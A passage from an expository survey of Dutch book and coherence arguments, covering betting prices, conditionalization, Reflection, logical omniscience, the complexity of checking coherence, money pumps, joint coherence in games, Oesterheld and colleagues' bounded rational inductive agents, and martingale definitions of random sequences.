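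An agent with a definite credence can sensibly set different prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin, and the agent's credence in heads is 0.5. There is a 20% chance that the bettor has seen the coin and will choose the winning side. Otherwise, the bettor will choose at random. The chance that the bettor wants to buy a bet on heads is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the coin landed heads, and 0.4 if it landed tails. So when the bettor asks to buy heads, the agent should raise its credence in heads to 0.6 and sell for no less than that. By the same reasoning, it should buy for no more than 0.4.

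If the bettor is certain to have seen the coin and the agent has to trade at 0.5, the agent will lose 0.50. The loss doesn't show whether the agent is rational, because anyone who didn't know how the coin landed would lose the same amount. The only safe price is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, and the agent can't know which without looking.

A Dutch book is a single set of stakes that makes the agent lose in every outcome. The bettor who has seen the coin is also certain to win, but does it by buying heads if the coin landed heads and selling it if the coin landed tails. Either bet alone could have made the agent money, so the loss isn't a Dutch book. A bettor who knows the outcome can exploit any agent with an intermediate price, even a coherent one, whereas only an incoherent agent is open to a Dutch book.

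### Bets before and after learning something

The bettor may also come back after the agent has learned something. Let A again be "it will rain tomorrow", and let E be "the barometer will fall tonight". The agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.4 in "A and E", so its conditional credence in A given E is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the rule of conditionalization, if the agent learns E and nothing else, it should adopt this conditional credence as its new credence in A.

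According to Skyrms, Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditionalization without giving a betting argument for it, and Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that no such argument was possible. De Finetti had shown only that, before the agent learns anything, 0.8 is the right price for a bet on A that the parties cancel if E is false. David Lewis then found an argument about what the agent should do after learning something, which Paul Teller published in 1973.

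Suppose the agent's rule is to move its price for A to 0.6 if the barometer falls (E). This evening, the bettor sells the agent three bets: one that pays 1 if A and E are both true, one that pays 0.80 if E is false, and one that pays 0.20 if E is true. If the barometer falls, the bettor also buys a bet on A from the agent at the new price.

| The agent's net result | Barometer doesn't fall | Falls, then rain | Falls, then no rain |
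|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A and E" for 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Buys 0.80 if E is false, for 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Buys 0.20 if E is true, for 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Sells A for 0.60 | no bet | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| All together | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The first two bets together amount to a bet on A at 0.80 that holds only if the barometer falls. The agent later sells that bet for 0.60, and the third bet ensures that the agent also loses money if the barometer doesn't fall. Here too, Skyrms regards the loss as a symptom of the agent's commitment to two different prices for the same conditional bet.

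The bettor has to choose the first three bets this evening, before anyone knows what the barometer will do, so the strategy works only if the bettor already knows the agent's rule. If the agent moved to 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same four bets would earn it 0.20 whenever the barometer fell. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that an agent with no rule, which makes up its mind on the night, isn't open to this strategy even if it ends up at 0.6. If the agent isn't firmly committed to a rule, the bettor can sometimes still succeed by adding a side bet that pays if the agent doesn't change its mind as predicted, but the agent must have a definite credence that it will change its mind in that way. So the argument gives an agent a reason not to plan to break conditionalization, but it doesn't show that an agent that breaks it without a plan is irrational.

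Van Fraassen used a similar strategy in 1984 to defend a much more controversial principle, which he called Reflection. It requires an agent's credence in A, on the supposition that its later credence in A will be r, to be r already. If you are sure that you'll be 90% confident of rain by this evening, you should be 90% confident now. Otherwise a bettor can trade with you now at one price and reverse the trade this evening at another.

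David Christensen replied in 1991 with the case of a man who has just taken a drug. The man knows that in an hour it will convince him that he can fly but otherwise leave his mind clear. His credence that he can fly is 0.01 now and will be 0.95 in an hour. A bettor can buy a bet on his flying from him for 0.01 now and sell it back to him for 0.95 then, which guarantees him a loss of 0.94. He could avoid this loss by following Reflection, but he would then have to believe now that he can fly, which would be irrational.

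Christensen concluded that bets made at different times don't reveal irrational inconsistency. He compared the agent's earlier and later selves to a husband and wife with different opinions. A bettor can profit by buying bets from one and selling them to the other, but neither spouse need be irrational. But Lewis's strategy also depends on bets made at different times, so Christensen's reasoning seems to defeat the argument for conditionalization as well.

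Christopher Hitchcock tried to separate the two by restricting what the bettor may know. In an example he took from William Talbott, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. In a year she'll have forgotten, and because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence will be 0.1. A bettor can sell her a bet on last night's spaghetti for 0.99 and buy it back a year later for 0.10. This works only if she has also forgotten the first bet, because remembering it would let her work out what she ate. The bettor remembers it, and so has information she lacks. Hitchcock held that such a book doesn't show whether she is rational.

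Hitchcock applied the same test to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. A drug erases her memory of each awakening. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Hitchcock showed that a bettor could exploit either answer, but would need different knowledge in each case.

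Suppose Beauty still gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. On Sunday she makes an even bet of 15 on tails, and each time she wakes she makes an even bet of 10 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. She loses 5 either way, and a bettor who goes through the whole experiment with her, including taking the drugs, could arrange these bets. Now suppose she switches to 1/3. A bettor could sell her a bet on heads for 1/2 on Sunday and buy it back for 1/3 on Monday, but would have to know which day it is to avoid buying it again on Tuesday. Hitchcock therefore counted only the Dutch book against 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this book exploits the design of the experiment as well as Beauty's beliefs, because she makes the bet on heads a second time only when it is sure to lose.

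Restricting the bettor's knowledge doesn't solve the drug case, as Hitchcock admitted. The man who has taken the drug remembers everything, and the bettor knows nothing that he doesn't. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks the bettor's knowledge is irrelevant, because whether somebody's beliefs are inconsistent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. She prefers Rachael Briggs's distinction between books that reveal inconsistency and books that reveal only self-doubt, although she finds Briggs's notion of inconsistency unclear. The distinction correctly implies that the man isn't irrational. But his loss is as certain as any other, so an account that excuses him can't treat a sure loss as enough to make somebody irrational.

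### Bettors who know more logic

Unlike the coin's outcome, a theorem's truth could not have been otherwise. An agent that prices a theorem at 0.5 and trades with a bettor who has a proof is therefore open to a real Dutch book and will certainly lose 0.50. The agent is incoherent by de Finetti's standard, even if it has never heard of the proof and its price is sensible given its evidence.

Such a bettor also rewards false confidence. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 that a certain digit of π is 7 and must trade with someone who has calculated the digit. If the agent quotes 0.1, its expected loss by its own credences is 0.18. If it quotes 0, it loses either 1 or nothing, and its expected loss is 0.10. The agent's loss is the distance between its quote and the truth, which is the unsquared penalty that de Finetti avoided.

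In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1967) used a remote digit of π to show what was wrong with the theory he had helped to build. Someone who has to bet on the digit must calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to make the theory allow for the cost of thinking would end in paradox, though he couldn't prove it. One obstacle is that working out whether a calculation is worth its cost takes another calculation, which has its own cost.

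Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view, someone who knows p and knows that p implies q, but has never put the two together, can still treat q as an open question. The bettor may use only the logic that the agent knows, so an agent that hasn't calculated the digit can safely price each of the ten candidates at 0.1.

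This weaker coherence still rules out some prices. Suppose the agent prices "the digit is a 7" at 0.10 and "the digit is odd" at 0.05. The agent knows that 7 is odd, so a bettor is allowed to exploit this by selling the agent the first bet and buying the second from it. The agent will lose 0.05 if the digit is 7 or even, and 1.05 if it is any other odd number.

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires an agent's credences to respect only the logical relations that it can establish within the limited set of sentences it is considering. For example, a 500-digit number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The proof uses other sentences, about the remainders of powers of 10. An agent that isn't considering those sentences may price the two divisibility claims differently, but once it adds them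 to the set, the two prices must agree.

Both proposals make the standard easier to meet for agents that think less. An agent that had never noticed that 7 is odd could keep its prices of 0.10 and 0.05. Vineberg's point about inconsistency counts against both proposals too, since the two prices are inconsistent whether or not the agent notices. But she also thinks it would be hopeless and counterproductive for most people to try to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. She doesn't think people become more rational by withholding an opinion on an unproved theorem when they have evidence about it.

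Another approach limits how much the bettor can calculate. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) sets out a theory of fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and discusses arbitrage by traders with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict their traders to polynomial time.

### How hard it is to check

Even in a logic with no numbers or quantifiers, an agent may be unable to tell whether it is coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that checking coherence for a finite set of events is equivalent to probabilistic satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of sentences with a probability for each, the task is to decide whether the agent's point lies in the convex hull, which means whether some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes gives every sentence its stated probability.

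The hull has too many corners to check one by one. If the sentences are built from n simple statements, there are up to 2ⁿ outcomes. For 300 simple statements, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast general method of finding solutions would also solve a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

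Deciding whether the probabilities of K sentences are coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, if the probabilities are coherent, some solution gives weight to at most K + 1 outcomes, and that solution can be checked quickly. It is also NP-hard, because when all the probabilities are 1, the problem is whether the sentences can all be true together, which is itself NP-complete.

The difficulty also affects the bettor. A coherent agent could prove that it is safe by showing a short list of outcomes and weights. A Dutch book can also be written as a short list of stakes, but proving that the bettor wins in every outcome may require ruling out an astronomical number of exceptions. So an agent may be open to a Dutch book that neither it nor anyone it meets could recognize.

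Separate buying and selling prices don't make the worst cases easier. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* represents an agent's opinions by a set of probability functions, as Walley's theory does, and finds that the corresponding problem is still NP-complete. Conditional probabilities can make the problem harder. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, it becomes PSPACE-complete if a single constraint can combine probabilities that depend on different conditions, such as "rain is twice as likely after the barometer falls as after it rises". Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For first-order logic, no method, however slow, works in general, because no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

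### Rules and requirements

| Rule about the bettor or the bets | What an agent needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| Finitely many bets, on either side of one price | Prices that obey the axioms of probability |
| Infinitely many bets, with a finite sum at stake | Countable additivity as well |
| Infinitely many bets, with no limit on the stakes | Certainty that one of finitely many possibilities is true |
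| The agent may decline to trade between its buying and selling prices | At least one probability function that fits between the prices |
| The bettor has seen the outcome | Knowledge of the outcome |
| The bettor knows the agent's rule for learning and can return later | Conditionalization, if the agent has a rule at all |
| The bettor knows how the agent's credences will change for any reason | Reflection, even for somebody who has taken the drug |
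| The bettor can use only the logic that the agent knows (Hacking) | Prices that fit the logical relations it knows |
| The bettor can use only proofs within a limited set of sentences (Gaifman) | Prices that fit the relations it can prove within that set |
| The bettor can use any proof | Logical omniscience |

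## Can such a criterion judge choices as well as beliefs?

An agent can lose money through its preferences alone, without assigning any probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the preferred item. It starts with C. A trader swaps C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and charges 1 each time. The agent has C again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

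The agent is sure to lose the 3 if it considers each swap on its own. Suppose instead it knows that the trader will offer these three swaps in order and leave for good after a refusal. It can predict that once it has A it will pay for C, so accepting the second swap would leave it with C, and it would rather keep B. It therefore pays 1 for B and stops there, which is a result it likes. Foresight doesn't help against a trader who makes an offer on three occasions regardless of the agent's earlier answers. If the agent refuses one swap and accepts the other two, it will end with A instead of C, and it would pay the extra 1 to avoid that. So it accepts all three swaps, even though it foresees the loss. The argument therefore has to assume either a short-sighted agent or a persistent trader.

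### Extracting money from a group

A group of people can be exploited even if each member's choice is defensible. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) extends de Finetti's coherence to games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. The exploiter is an outside observer who bets with all the players. In this model, the players know one another's payoffs and value every unit of money equally.

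The observer needs bets that the players will accept, and Nau and McCardle derive these from the players' choices. A player who chooses one strategy over another presumably prefers its payoffs, so she should accept a bet that pays her the difference between what her chosen strategy earns and what the other would have earned. The bet applies only if she makes that choice.

For example, Ann and Bob own neighbouring cafés, and each has to decide whether to close early or late.

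| | Bob closes late | Bob closes early |
|---|---|---|
| Ann closes late | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 4, Bob 2 |
| Ann closes early | Ann 1, Bob 4 | Ann 3, Bob 2 |

Ann earns 1 more by closing late, whatever Bob does, so if she closes early, she accepts a bet that is certain to cost her 1. Bob does better by closing late only if Ann closes early. If he closes late, he accepts a bet that wins him 2 if Ann closes early and costs him 1 if she closes late. The observer takes Ann's bet three times and Bob's once.

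| The observer's gain | From Ann | From Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both close late | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Ann late, Bob early | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann early, Bob late | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Both close early | +3 | 0 | +3 |

An outcome is jointly coherent if no set of bets lets the observer make money in that outcome without risking a loss in another. Here the only jointly coherent outcome is that Ann closes late and Bob closes early. If both close late, Bob loses 1, although his choice makes sense if he expected Ann to close early. But closing early would have been incoherent for Ann, and the observer can use her bet to insure against it. Joint coherence thus requires players not to bet on one another's incoherence.

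The paper's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, which a traffic light can illustrate. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossroads. If only one goes, that driver gets 3 and the one who waits gets 1. They get 2 each if both wait, and 0 each if both go and crash. A light shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. If the other driver obeys the light, waiting at green lowers a driver's payoff from 3 to 2, and going at red lowers it from 1 to 0. Neither driver can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

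Drivers who ignore the light and crash are jointly coherent too. To profit from a crash, the observer has to bet with a driver who goes, and she loses 1 on that bet if the other driver waits. She can't cover this loss by betting with the driver who waits, because she also loses 1 on that bet when the other driver goes. The same result follows from the theorem, because if each driver decides by tossing a coin, neither can expect to do better by choosing differently, and they crash a quarter of the time.

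Joint coherence can also rule out an outcome that everyone would prefer. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 0.75 each if both cooperate and 0.25 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 0.25 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the observer can collect 0.25 from each cooperator. Two cooperators who pay her once still have 0.50 each, twice as much as two defectors. The observer could raise the stakes until they were worse off, but only if they kept accepting her bets. A player who cooperates because he expects a similar opponent to choose as he does has no reason to accept, since the bet makes sense only if the opponent would have made the same choice had he defected.

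Aumann had assumed that all players start from the same probabilities. Nau and McCardle instead show that players who give the observer no riskless profit must behave as if they did. In a later paper, *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991), they complained that economists usually treat the absence of arbitrage as a by-product of rationality instead of its definition. *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends the results to players who dislike risk. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025), Nau concludes that correlated equilibrium is more fundamental than Nash equilibrium, the better-known concept in which players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

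### Promises and tests

The café owners know what each choice pays, but the agent that Oesterheld and colleagues study has to find out. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and states an estimate of its reward before receiving it. The reward is between 0 and 1. The agent never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this.

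The agent's challengers are hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a specific reward for choosing it. The class might contain, for instance, every rule that a computer can work out within a given time.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No overestimation | The average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards is at most 0 in the limit |
| Rejecting a hypothesis | Giving an estimate lower than the hypothesis's promise in that round |
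| Test set | A set of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended |
| Record | The total, over the test set so far, of the reward minus the promise |
| Covering a hypothesis | Rejecting it only finitely often, or having a test set on which its record falls without limit as the rejections continue |

A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that doesn't overestimate and that covers every hypothesis in the class. Either condition alone is easy to meet. An agent can cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, because it then never rejects anything, however badly it chooses. It can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0. But when there is a reliable promise of 0.7, an agent that meets both conditions has to raise its estimate to 0.7 and then earn 0.7 on average.

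This definition replaces the exploiter who takes the agent's money with a hypothesis that forever predicts a higher payoff than the agent expects, and that the agent's tests never discredit.

### Digits of π and an adversarial offer

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or the 2^t-th binary digit of π as its payoff. Nobody knows a quick way to predict such digits better than chance. A sensible agent would take x when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below. Two kinds of hypothesis are enough to make a BRIA do this.

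One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. The payoff equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on any test set and can't fall without limit. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn at least the average of the x's. But it could meet that requirement by always taking x, even when x is 0.1.

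Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.4. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can't choose to test this hypothesis only when the digit is 0. A thousand tests will yield about 500, against 400 promised, so the record rises by about 100. The agent must eventually estimate at least 0.4. The same reasoning applies to promises of 0.49, 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least 0.5.

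The agent now has to earn, on average, the larger of 0.5 and x. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking x would earn 0.45 per round, and always taking the digit about 0.50. The agent has to earn 0.55, so it must take x when it is 0.6 and the digit when x is 0.3, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A BRIA may still get a single choice between 0.6 and a remote digit wrong, provided that it learns from enough similar choices.

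The Simplified Adversarial Offer is a harder case, because the value of one option depends on the agent's choice. Option a₀ pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, would contradict itself. If it knew it would choose a₀, it would know a₁ was worth 1 and choose a₁ instead. If it knew it would choose a₁, it would know a₁ was worth 0 and choose a₀.

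A BRIA has no such difficulty. Following a hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises 0.5 always yields at least 0.5, so the agent must come to earn at least that much on average. Option a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take a₀ in nearly every round. It will keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1, but it must also keep testing it. Each test yields 0 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, which justifies the rejections.

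### An auction that produces such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account in a virtual currency and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises more than it delivers loses money and soon can't bid enough to win.

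A good hypothesis might fail its early tests by chance, so every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. In one scheme, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the amount paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks toward 0. After a million rounds, hypothesis 1 has received about 14.4 and all the hypotheses together about 23.7, an average of less than 0.00003 per round.

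These two properties of the allowances give the two parts of the definition. The agent overestimates only when a winner pays more than it gets back, and the winners can't lose more than they have received in allowances, so the average overestimate shrinks to 0. Suppose the agent rejects some hypothesis infinitely often. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have had too little money to bid what it promised. Because its total allowance grows without limit, it can stay short of money only by losing an unlimited amount in tests, so its record falls without limit.

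In the adversarial offer, suppose that hypothesis 1 recommends a₁ and falsely promises 1, while its only rival accurately bids 0.5 for a₀. Hypothesis 1 must bid a little over 0.5 to win, and it loses its whole bid each time it wins. Because its allowances arrive more and more slowly, it wins fewer than 30 times in the first million rounds.

Oesterheld told Filan, the host of a podcast on AI risk, that this is an unavoidable drawback for any agent that learns only from its own choices. The agent will occasionally follow a hypothesis that has always done terribly. A BRIA therefore never settles on an answer for good. It keeps making mistakes, but their frequency goes to 0.

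### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main theorems. Theorem 1 shows that the auction works for any sequence of decisions and takes little computation to run. If each hypothesis takes at most a certain time to compute, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

Theorem 2 shows that, apart from trivial cases, an agent needs more computation than the hypotheses it has to cover. Suppose an agent could cover every hypothesis computable within a time limit while keeping to that limit itself. Then one of those hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but would never test it, because it never takes the recommended option.

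By Theorem 3, if the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least L in each round, where L may vary, its average reward in the limit will be at least the average of L. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to money extraction. Suppose a trader offers the agent deals, and declining them leaves it with 0.5. In the long run the agent gets at least 0.5 per round, so it doesn't lose to the trader on average.

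This protects the agent less than de Finetti's coherence does, because a BRIA can accept a Dutch book in any particular round. Its total loss can grow forever, as long as its average loss per round goes to 0. In the auction for the adversarial offer, the agent loses 0.5 each time it tests the dishonest hypothesis, which adds up to roughly 14 after a million rounds and 21 after a billion. Logical induction is stricter in this respect, since its test depends on a trader's total gains, not the average.

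Theorem 4 generalizes the example of π. If an option's payoffs look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent will earn at least their average. The payoffs have to be unpredictable to the agent itself, not just to the hypotheses, because the agent chooses when to test each hypothesis. If it could predict the digits, it could discredit a good hypothesis by testing it only when the payoff will be low.

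Theorem 5 is about two BRIAs that play the same game against each other in every round. It is a folk theorem, meaning a result showing that many different outcomes can persist when players meet repeatedly. Each BRIA eventually gets at least its maximin payoff on average, which is the most it could guarantee itself with one fixed option. Conversely, for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the maximin payoff is 0.25, so BRIAs can learn to cooperate and get nearly 0.75 each, whereas joint coherence allows only mutual defection.

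A BRIA cares only about the current round, so its cooperation can't come from fear of retaliation, the usual explanation in repeated games. In the proof, the two agents cooperate in most rounds and test rival hypotheses only in a few others, when the opponent plays whatever is worst for the agent doing the testing. A hypothesis might recommend defecting and promise 0.9, which would be accurate against a cooperator. But the agent tests it only against a defector, where it earns 0.25, far less than it promised. The definition allows such tests, although few people would consider them fair.

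The theorem also doesn't show that cooperation is likely. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA would learn to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because the copy would defect whenever the BRIA did. But if hypotheses can make the two agents' choices differ, for instance by basing them on a pixel in a camera image, some can profit by recommending defection when the other agent cooperates. The agents in his experiments, which used simple hypotheses, generally learned to defect, and he was unsure whether cooperation could arise without careful tuning.

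### Why not minimize regret?

Computer scientists usually judge a learner of this sort by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned over all the rounds by following the best expert in some set. A good learner's average regret goes to 0. The experts are much like hypotheses, except that their recommendations don't come with a promised reward.

In the adversarial offer, no deterministic agent can avoid regret. An agent that always takes a₀ earns 0.5 and regrets not taking a₁, which would have paid 1 if everything else had stayed the same. An agent that often takes a₁ earns 0 in those rounds and regrets not taking a₀. An agent can avoid regret by choosing at random if the environment can't predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that real computer programs can almost always randomize in this way, but object to a theory of rational choice that depends on it.

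Their stronger objection is that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses a₁. The environment computes p, then sets the reward for a₁ to 0.25 + p/2 and the reward for a₂ to p/4 more than that.

| The agent always chooses | Reward | What the other option was worth | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

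An agent that minimizes regret has to choose a₂ and earn a third as much. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take a choice's connection with a prediction into account. Some philosophers would defend a₂ because it is worth more than a₁ at any given value of p. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the controversy. Their own criterion isn't neutral, since BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by the results an agent would expect on learning that it had chosen that option.

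BRIAs can also draw on many specialists, an advantage that doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis can promise 0 in most rounds and bid seriously only on decisions in its specialty. According to Oesterheld, a regret minimizer generally learns only which single expert is best overall.

### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian account for limited computing power by asking which program is best for a particular machine, rather than which action is best. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the machine has a higher expected score, given a probability for each environment it might face. The time a program spends computing counts against it whenever delay lowers the score.

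Suppose a mail sorter must decide within 6 seconds where to send a letter. One procedure takes 5 seconds and has an expected score of 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and has an expected score of 0.7. The bounded-optimal program uses the faster procedure because the slower one would miss the deadline. Some chess program must also be best under tournament conditions on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, but Russell and Subramanian don't say which.

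Bounded optimality therefore sets a definite standard but doesn't always provide a way to meet it. A designer has to search an enormous set of programs, and Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent. A BRIA is easy to construct and needs no probabilities for environments, but the definition doesn't constrain its behavior over any finite period. An agent that behaves absurdly for its first billion rounds can still be a BRIA, though it is unlikely to be the best program for its machine, as bounded optimality requires.

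### Why good predictions aren't enough

A logical inductor makes good predictions with limited computing power, but an agent that uses one to choose the option with the highest predicted reward may never correct a bad estimate, because it sees only the result of the option it takes. Suppose the inductor's prices imply that the left-hand box will pay 0.2 and the right-hand box 0.5, when the left-hand box would really pay 0.9. The agent takes the right-hand box every time. Bets on what the left-hand box would pay if chosen never pay out, so no trader can make money by correcting the mistake.

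In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld compared this with advice. You can ignore somebody's predictions and still find out later whether they were right, but if you ignore somebody's advice to exercise more, you never find out. A BRIA avoids the problem because it has to act on the recommendations it tests. A logical inductor could also choose at random now and then, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to require that. They conjecture that one could construct a BRIA from a logical inductor with some randomness, and leave open whether a stronger BRIA criterion could make the agent's estimates coherent.

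### Rewards that come later

The BRIA criterion counts only the reward of the current round. If a blue box gives 0.9 today but lowers every reward to 0.1 for the next thousand days, a BRIA should learn to take it whenever the alternative gives less than 0.9 today. Theorem 3 doesn't prevent this, because it compares the agent's rewards with what was available in the rounds it actually faced, including the thousand bad days. A trader could exploit this by paying the agent a little now for a deal that costs it much more later.

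One remedy is to treat a whole plan as a single choice. This works if the agent's life divides into separate episodes, like games of chess. For an agent whose life never starts over, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could bid on the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. He hadn't analysed this in detail, but he noted that a hypothesis with a hundred-step plan could be outbid at some of the steps, which would ruin the plan. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per step, the plan has only a 37% chance of being completed, so the hypothesis must bid much less than the completed plan would be worth.

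The online post *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a bidder buy a whole sequence of actions. If the owner never has to sell, a bidder that was rich at the start can keep control and shut out better ones. If the owner must sell to anyone who offers more, a better action can lose to a worse one. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss and then pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails. It is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay 10. But after the toss, a "hyena" can offer 11 for heads and nothing for tails. The sensible bidder now gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, and will lose the auction to an action worth 9.

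Competition would reduce this problem, since rival hyenas would raise the price after heads towards 15. Older designs also rely on competition, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace them back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". Programs bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program that leaves the world in a valuable state therefore earns money even if the reward comes much later. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner a small rent at each step, so that it can't hold out forever. They also report a proof that, with a suitable auction, a Nash equilibrium among the bidders produces the best overall behaviour. But that result applies only once the bidders have reached equilibrium, whereas the BRIA theorems hold for any collection of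 hypotheses.

*A law of large numbers for predicting several steps ahead* (2025) shows that if the loss from each decision becomes known within K steps, a Bayesian strategy will very probably do almost as well as any other over a period much longer than K. This covers a farmer who waits months to learn whether each sowing was wise. It doesn't cover the blue box, because it assumes that each loss depends on one decision and not on how decisions combine. The strategy must also minimize expected loss at every step, which an agent with limited computing power may be unable to do.

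*Economy of Minds* (2026) does cover sequences of decisions, using a system where agents bid for the right to take each step. If every winner's action is within ε of the best available, measured by its long-run value, the total loss over H steps is at most ε × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)), where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss is never more than 0.1, however long the plan. The paper also proves that the winner's action is within 2β of the best if every bid is within β of the true long-run value. This result assumes accurate bids, whereas in the one-step auction the agent learns which hypotheses' promises to trust even when their bids are wildly inaccurate.

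## Where else is quality defined by which challengers one can withstand?

A coherent agent has to withstand bookmakers, and a BRIA has to withstand hypotheses. Random sequences, efficient markets and good forecasts can also be defined by the challengers they withstand.

### Random sequences

Suppose somebody claims that tossing a fair coin produced 0101010101…, alternating forever. Hardly anyone would believe the claim, even though half of the digits are 1s, as expected. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) describes a century of attempts to explain why such a sequence isn't random, many of which involve a gambler.

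In Jean Ville's 1930s version, the gambler starts with 1 unit of capital. Before each digit, she may stake any part of her capital on 0 or 1 at even odds, but she can't borrow. She wins against the sequence if her capital eventually exceeds any given amount. Against the alternating sequence, she can watch the first digit and then stake everything on a change each time, which gives her 1,024 units after ten bets.

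A strategy is a function m that gives the gambler's capital m(x) after any finite string of digits x. Because the odds are even,

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2,

where x0 and x1 are the string x with a 0 or a 1 added. Ville called such a function a martingale. A sequence is random relative to a class of martingales if none of them wins against it. As in logical induction, the challenger succeeds by making unlimited gains on a limited risk.

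If the class included every martingale, no sequence would be random, because for any sequence some martingale stakes everything on the right digit each time.

Richard von Mises had proposed a different test in 1919, which required the proportion of 1s to stay the same in any subsequence that a rule could pick out without looking ahead. The alternating sequence fails because its even-numbered digits are all 1s. But Ville showed that, for any list of such rules, some sequence passes them all even though its running count of 1s never exceeds its running count of 0s. A gambler who knows this can safely stake everything on 0 whenever the counts are level. If they are level infinitely often, she wins, and similar strategies cover the other cases. So Ville's gamblers can rule out some sequences that pass von Mises's test.

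As with exploiters, a larger class of strategies gives a stricter test.

| Strategies in the class | Sequences that withstand them |
|---|---|
| Those a computer can work out in polynomial time | Many, including some that a computer can generate |
| Those a computer can work out at all | Only sequences that no computer can generate |
| Those whose capital a computer can approximate from below | Fewer still, known as Martin-Löf random sequences |
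| All strategies | None |

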